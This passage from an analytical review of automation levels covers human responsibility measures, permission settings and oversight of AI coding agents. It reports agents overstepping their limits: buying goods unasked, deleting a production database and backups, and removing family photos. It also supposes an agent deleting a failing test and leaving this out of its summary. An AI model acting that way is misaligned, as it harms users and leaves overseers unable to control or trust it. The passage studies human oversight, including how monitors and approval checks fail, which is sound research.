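Suppose the computer recognizes 95% of such dangers, always detects whether the driver is braking, and 70% of drivers respond to a warning in time. Automatic braking would then prevent 95% of the accidents, while a warning would prevent 66.5%. The whole difference comes from not leaving the decision to the driver. But if the computer wrongly detects a danger, a warning is merely annoying, while emergency braking could cause the car behind to hit this one.

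An override doesn't remove the conflict, because either the driver or the car must have final control during the critical second or two. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car. With *soft protection*, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it. With *hard protection*, the car briefly stops responding to the driver's steering. Muslim and Itoh cite an earlier comparison in which hard protection was safer but drivers accepted soft protection more readily. For this one decision, the driver's control falls as the machine's rises, as a single scale would suggest.

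Shneiderman allows for such cases, accepting that airbags leave no time for human control, and he warns against too much control on either side. Boeing left an automatic system on the 737 MAX out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Interlocks, however, rightly stop pilots from engaging reverse thrust in the air. His two axes usefully correct the idea that more automation always means less user control. But they can't be used to decide whether the person or the machine should prevail in a particular disagreement, and Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that the machine sometimes must, for safety.

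### Measuring a person's contribution

Douer and Meyer's model puts a number on causal responsibility. It asks how much uncertainty about the final action remains once we know everything the machine sensed, worked out and recommended. They attribute what remains to the person:

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken and Y is the machine's information. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which equals −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains when Y is known, and it equals H(Z, Y) − H(Y). (Some later papers on the model misprint the last term.) The result is 0 if the machine's information completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it.

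Suppose the level 4 adviser recommends a climb in half of all conflicts and a turn in the other half. The controller rejects 10% of each kind of recommendation and gives the other instruction instead. Climbs and turns remain equally common, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the two possible actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits. Her causal responsibility is H(Z | Y) / H(Z), or 47%.

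| Recommendations she accepts | Her causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

The level of automation and her authority are the same in every row. Rejecting one recommendation in ten gives her nearly half the responsibility, so the measure is not the share of decisions she changed.

The measure also doesn't show whether her rejections were good decisions. A controller who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%. One who always did the opposite of what the adviser recommended would score zero, because her actions could still be predicted perfectly from the advice. Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their theoretical calculations by assuming a rational person who makes the best use of the available information, but it returns when researchers calculate the score from people's actual behavior.

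### When the final say adds little

Douer and Meyer first applied the measure to a weapon that identifies targets automatically. One version fires only if the operator authorizes it, and the other fires unless the operator stops it. In both, the operator has the final say and some independent information about each target. But a rational operator defers to the weapon when it is better at telling targets from other objects. If it is more than twice as good as the operator, the operator's causal responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, that responsibility is close to zero.

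The operator contributes more if his values differ greatly from the designers', for example if he thinks hitting a civilian is far worse than they assumed. With a weapon three times as good as he is, his share could then rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. He has a reason to reject some of the weapon's recommendations even though he is worse at judging what the object is.

Both versions of the weapon get the same score, although they correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. The scores are equal because the model leaves out time and assumes that the operator always makes a decision. They do not reflect the difference a distracted operator would make, so they do not show that the two designs are equally safe.

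Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students who acted as factory inspectors. Each product appeared as a rectangle, and defective products tended to be taller. A red or green light showed how an automatic aid had classified the product. For half the students, the heights of good and defective products overlapped so much that the two kinds were hard to tell apart. Every student used two aids, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time.

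| Student's task | Aid | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The large gap in the second row came from students who overestimated themselves. They did worse with the accurate aid than they would have by just following its light. More human responsibility meant more mistakes, so a designer shouldn't try to make the score as high as possible.

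Across this experiment and a second one with 30 students, the correlation between predicted and measured averages was 0.98. But there were only six averages, and a high correlation is possible even when some predictions are far too low. The same gap appeared in the second experiment, with 43% measured against 12% predicted. The model is good at predicting when people will contribute more or less, but it overestimates how readily they defer to a machine that is better than they are.

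Observers may judge a person's contribution differently from how that person judges it. In Douer and Meyer's (2020) *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, 30 students did the hard version of the task while 30 others watched. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students doing the task rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the less accurate aid and 2.5 with the more accurate one. The observers adjusted less for the aid's accuracy, rating the contribution at 4.2 and 3.1 respectively.

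### A ruined tank of milk

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty, a rate of one false alert in nearly 3,900.

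Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels. The operator can climb up and look first, but if the tank is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator suspects that an alert is false, the chance that the tank contains milk is only about 0.2%, so the expected loss is about 11 shekels from flushing and nearly 750 from checking. The best policy is to flush the tank every time, and an operator who does so has a causal responsibility of zero.

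The researchers asked five employees about a case in which an operator had followed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, a production worker and two managers thought the operator bore most or all of it.

Douer and colleagues see this as a bias against operators, but five people are too few to establish one, and the supervisor had a point. In the story, the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a tank lasts about four hours. Knowing this gave much better grounds for doubting the alert than an operator's usual memory does. The supervisor thought the operator should have called to ask, but making that a general rule would mean about 144 calls a day to catch one fault a month.

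The score of zero is an average over all alerts, so it can't show who was responsible for this one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the model to single past events. One of its measures is the person's unique share of the information behind the decision, which is closer to what the supervisor and the operator disagreed about. This measure also suggests a remedy. If the screen showed when somebody had last filled each tank, the operator would have a good reason to question the rare alert that came too soon. The level of automation would stay the same, because the sensor and the button would work as before.

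## Whether the taxonomies can describe open-ended AI assistants and agents

The taxonomies are built around fixed functions, like those of the sensor and button in the cheese factory. A designer names a function, such as finding conflicts between aircraft, and then decides how much of it a machine should do. An AI assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, has no fixed function, because its task depends on what the user asks for next.

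Suppose a user's boiler has stopped working and she gives an assistant the manual. She asks for a summary, then what the error code means, then which part she needs, and finally tells the assistant to order it. In one conversation, the assistant has analysed information, recommended a decision and carried out an action. The user's requests set the stage and level of automation each time, within the limits the designer had set.

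A request can also leave unclear which level of automation the user wants. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. He had presumably expected a few options, which is level 3 of the ten-level scale, and got something closer to level 7.

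An agent, such as Operator, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act on files, accounts and websites. Wang and colleagues point out that research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators and fixed functions, while ordinary users give agents open-ended tasks in their own words.

### One coding session, step by step

Coding agents, which write and run software, are a good test of the taxonomies. Yan (2026) observes in *Losing and Reclaiming Control* that they combine all the stages of automation in one chat window, where the user may see only a single reply.

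Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to find out why some customers are charged twice and fix the problem. The agent may read and edit files freely but must ask before changing the live site. The table lists the stage and level of each step. The numbers are from the 2000 version of the ten-level scale, which covers only decisions, so the earlier stages are rated only as low or high.

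| Step | Stage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the project and reads 14 files | Information acquisition | High, because the agent picks the files |
| Concludes that a retried payment can go through twice | Information analysis | High |
| Proposes three changes, which the developer approves | Decision | 5 |
| Edits three files and displays the edits | Decision and action | 7 |
| Tests the result, finds an error and rewrites an edit, four times in a row | All four | 7 |
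| Asks to update the live site, and the developer agrees | Decision and action | 5 |
| Summarizes what it did | None | 7 or 9 |

This is more informative than a single level for the whole session, but several of the entries are debatable.

The agent's conclusion is an analysis, but it is also nearly a recommendation, because a precise description of a software fault often shows how to fix it. A pilot who learns that there is ice on the tailplane, by contrast, still has to remember what to do about it. If the agent had stopped after writing "the retry doesn't check whether the first payment succeeded", a rater could have called that either analysis or a level 4 suggestion.

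The edits are harder to classify. The developer approved the plan once, and the agent then took perhaps sixty actions without asking. The session is at level 5 if choosing how to fix the fault counts as the decision, and at level 7 if each edit counts as one. The same problem arose with the surgical robot that drills one hole, but a hospital could agree in advance on what counted as the task. The agent divides up its work as it goes, so nobody can list the subtasks beforehand.

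If the agent always provides a summary, the summary is at level 7. But the agent also chooses what to include. If it deleted a test that kept failing and didn't mention it in the summary, the deletion was at level 9, where the computer decides whether to tell the person.

The idea of rating each step separately already appears in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which notes that one AI system can help with several steps at different levels. Its example is a system that carries out an action the user chose (level 10) and then suggests an insight (level 4). But at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person, so an action the user chose does not belong there. This mistake is easy to make when one number covers both deciding and acting.

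The levels don't distinguish tasks by length or scope. Level 5 applies whether a developer approves a plan to rename a button, which takes the agent a minute, or a plan to rewrite the whole payment system, which takes it an hour. Miller's dimensions of delegation describe this difference better, because abstraction covers how broad the task is and aggregation covers the resources the agent controls.

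Running time alone would describe an agent poorly. In one of the incidents Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. They argue that what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between the times the person is involved. A useful description of an agent would therefore include what it can change before the person is next involved, and whether anyone can undo those changes.

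### Permission settings as levels

The old levels fit much better when applied to one type of action at a time, because agents already have separate settings for different types of action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could let it proceed without asking. The table shows how such settings correspond to the levels.

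| Setting for one type of action | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The agent can suggest the action, but the user has to carry it out | 4 |
| Ask | The agent acts if the user approves | 5 |
| Countdown | The agent acts unless the user cancels in time | 6 |
| Allow | The agent acts and displays the result | 7 |

In the example, the developer set editing files to level 7 and updating the live site to level 5. These levels describe the arrangement accurately, and a colleague could understand it without knowing anything about the payment fault. Although the function is open-ended, the agent can act on the outside world in relatively few ways.

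Van Tuijn and colleagues similarly give their naval boats different levels of automation for routine and sensitive actions. Users can lock critical tasks before a mission so that nobody can switch them to automatic once it is under way. They also warn that changeable settings may leave operators unsure who is in control.

The countdown fits coding agents least naturally. Someone who watches an agent work and can stop it has a kind of veto, but no guaranteed time to use it, and nine seconds would rarely be enough.

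The ten levels divide a decision between one person and one computer, so they have no place for a computer that supervises another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer mode of this kind, in which a second AI system, a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The company made this mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans from 14 August 2026. Most actions are at level 7 for the user but closer to level 5 for the agent, except that a machine gives the approval.

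The level of automation can also change during a session. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is adaptive automation, whereas a user who presses a key to change the mode is using adaptable automation. The older terms describe both cases well.

The main weakness of permission settings is that a "type of action" can be very broad. For example, permission to run Python programs covers almost anything, including deleting files. Anthropic regards such a rule as practically equivalent to allowing every command. A user who means to set one narrow activity to level 7 may therefore set nearly every activity to it.

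Users often can't tell what a setting covers. Yan reconstructed 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents. In 17 of them, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the software enforced it. No user reported noticing a problem before the agent began to act. Because Yan picked well-documented cases, these numbers don't show how common such problems are. The cases suggest, though, that a rater should check what an agent does instead of copying the level from its settings page.

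### The new autonomy levels

Researchers have also proposed new scales for AI. The table compares three of the best known.

| Scheme | What it orders | Levels, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | The AI's role | No AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, agent |
| Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents | The user's role | Operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer |
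| Levels of AI agent | What the model controls in the program | Simple processor, router, tool call, multi-step agent, fully autonomous agent |

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) ranks AI systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), mainly by how well they perform and how general they are. It rates autonomy on a separate scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts, such as checking grammar. At level 3 the two work as equals, and at level 5 the AI is fully autonomous. Better performance makes higher levels possible, but a lower level may still be preferable for teaching or safety.

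Morris and colleagues describe the scales of Sheridan and Parasuraman, in contrast to their own, as centred on the computer and on how much control designers give it. This is a little unfair, since the 1978 table set out what the person requests, approves and is told. The more important difference is that their own top level includes a standard of behaviour, because they assume that a level 5 system acts in line with people's aims and consults them when it should. A scale of autonomy should be able to classify badly behaved systems as well as good ones, but it is unclear where this scale would place an agent that buys eggs nobody ordered, since the agent acts alone but fails the standard.

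Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user. To show that this is a design choice, they keep the agent's model and tools the same at every level and give it the same request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes reports when asked.
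- Level 2, collaborator: they divide up the work, and the user can edit the agent's part or take it over.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's views. The user can comment and request changes but may be unable to take over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a login or a signature, for example to confirm the format of the report.
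- Level 5, observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its work and switch it off, but nothing else.

The example is a good argument that a capable agent need not be autonomous. But the levels, like the older ones, combine several things. From level 2 to level 3 the user can lose the power to take over, and from level 3 to level 4 the agent stops asking for advice. A coding agent that never asks for advice but lets the developer take over at any moment has one feature of level 4 and one of level 2, so it has no clear place on the scale. The degree of automation has a similar problem, since it leaves some pairs of systems unranked.

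A difference of one level can also overstate the difference in risk. Feng and colleagues themselves compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that can do so once the user clicks "approve". The risks are similar, but the second agent might seem much safer under a safety framework that tests only whether an agent can finish the job alone.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, somewhat as EASA gives an aviation system one fixed AI level. To find the level, a tester would first run the agent without help on a set of tasks. If it fell short of a chosen score, the tester would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it reached that score. This procedure partly undoes the distinction between autonomy and capability, because an agent designed to work alone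 would get a low level if it made so many mistakes that it needed help to reach the score.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) instead defines levels by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, a router chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs. A multi-step agent also determines whether to continue, and a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

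An engineer can check these levels by reading the program, which is an advantage over judging whether a user is a collaborator or a consultant. But an agent's level is a poor guide to what the user can stop. The agent at the online shop writes and runs new code, so the table puts it at the top level even if the developer approves every command. An agent that uses a ready-made function to transfer money without asking anybody ranks lower. The article's text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would probably exclude the shop's agent, so a rater has to choose between the table and the text.

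Mitchell and colleagues review the benefits and harms of agents and conclude that the risks to people grow as users give up control. That is plausible as a general tendency, but they don't measure how often systems at each level cause harm.

The three schemes describe the developer's session differently. In one, she is roughly an approver, because she approved a plan and a release. In another, the AI is an expert, because it led the work with her guidance. In the third, the program-based scale, the same agent is fully autonomous. The names are also confusing, because a "consultant" is the AI in one scheme and the user in another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes both schemes.

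Other schemes combine several attributes more openly. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels for scientific research, based on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who checks the results. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) derives its five levels from four kinds of authority and matches those levels to ranges of the Sheridan and Verplank scale. In either scheme, a system that is high on one attribute and low on another is again hard to rank.

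*AutoResearch AI* warns that its levels do not rank what is desirable in science. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the five user roles to help sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels. Coarse levels have lasted in aviation and driving for this kind of use.

Another advantage of coarse levels is that raters can agree on them. Wang and colleagues rated autonomy in 695 reported incidents as either low, if the user was involved in each of the AI's contributions, or high, if the AI led the work. Two raters agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 139 incidents (Cohen's kappa 0.95). The team could not use finer levels because incident reports seldom record what needed approval or what ran in the background.

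Of the incidents, 453 were at the low level and 242 at the high one. All twelve kinds of failure that the team identified occurred at both levels, though the level affected the form they took. For example, users at either level sometimes couldn't see what the AI was doing. At the low level, a smart speaker recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. At the high level, an agent tidying a desktop removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. These are publicized cases, so they can't show whether failures are more frequent at one level.

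### How people supervise agents

An agent's level of automation depends partly on how people use it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Part of this rise may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

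Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the agent's work between one message from the user and the next. The difference is probably because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt. Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching for trouble, which is closer to supervisory control.

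Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it. A turn's running time is also different from the task's difficulty, which researchers often measure by how long the task would take a person.

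How well people supervise is a separate question. Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of requests for permission to act, but this doesn't prove that they are careless, because most of the actions are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

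The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people don't need to approve every action. Still, the fall during the session is what we would expect from the older research on vigilance, and low stakes alone don't easily explain it, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Most of these testers, like the controller who accepts every suggestion, had level 5 authority but did not use it when it mattered.

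Users can also pay very different attention to two decisions at the same level. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to act, although both are at level 5. Users probably rejected some sound plans because they wanted to adjust them. But a plan is also easier to judge than a single command, because it shows what the commands are for. Asking for approval less often, and about larger choices, may therefore keep people more involved than asking every time.

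The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding them as a second check would have helped very little. People who saw fewer requests, and more doubtful ones, might do better.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model graded each session for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is only weak evidence against the view that risk rises as users give up control. Auto mode replaces the person's routine approval with an automatic check, which may account for the whole improvement. People also chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live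 systems themselves.

### Experiments that vary the stage or level

Experiments can avoid the problem of people choosing their own mode, but few have varied the stage or level of a language model's help. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. They compared an agent with a copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions. The agent reduced the effort needed to finish tasks and completed some that the developers might not have managed, but helping users understand what it was doing remained a challenge.

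This fits the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance. But moving from the copilot to the agent changed the stage, the level and the product all at once, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) separated an agent's planning from its execution. For each of six everyday tasks in a simulation, the agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. It used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. Of the 248 participants, one group had no part in either phase, one could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each step, and one could do both.

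The table shows the percentage of participants in each group whose task ended correctly, for three of the tasks and for all six.

| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Setting an alarm | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average of all six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The averages don't differ significantly, but they combine opposite effects from different tasks. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. People who could edit the plan sometimes fixed this, while those who could only check the steps never did. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, so checking the steps helped. In the alarm task, the plan was already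 correct, and people who could edit it made it worse.

Whether a person's involvement helped therefore depended on where the agent went wrong. A designer could not have predicted this from the degree of automation alone, but might have if they also knew the stage. Even so, the stages were not clearly separate, because choosing an itinerary is a decision but took place while the agent was carrying out the plan.

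He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. For the three flawed plans, they scored at most 27% of the answers in any group as correct and concluded that plausible plans mislead people. The scoring was rather strict, because it counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. One of those plans, for paying a credit card bill, led to the right result 78% of the time with no human help, so trusting it was fairly reasonable.

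*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research agent whose modes could separate stage from level more fully. The agent can run without people, stop for them at three fixed checkpoints, or stop for them at six important decisions. Two other modes each involve the researcher at three points, one mode before the experiment and the other after it. Comparing these two would test whether early or late involvement is more useful while holding the number of points constant.

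The agent also adjusts when it asks for approval. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled it, and goes ahead alone at stages where the researcher has nearly always approved. This saves time if the researcher reviewed the requests carefully. But a researcher who has stopped reading them also approves nearly everything, and the agent would then stop asking without anyone noticing that the checks had already failed. Two researchers with the same software and settings could also end up with different levels of automation.
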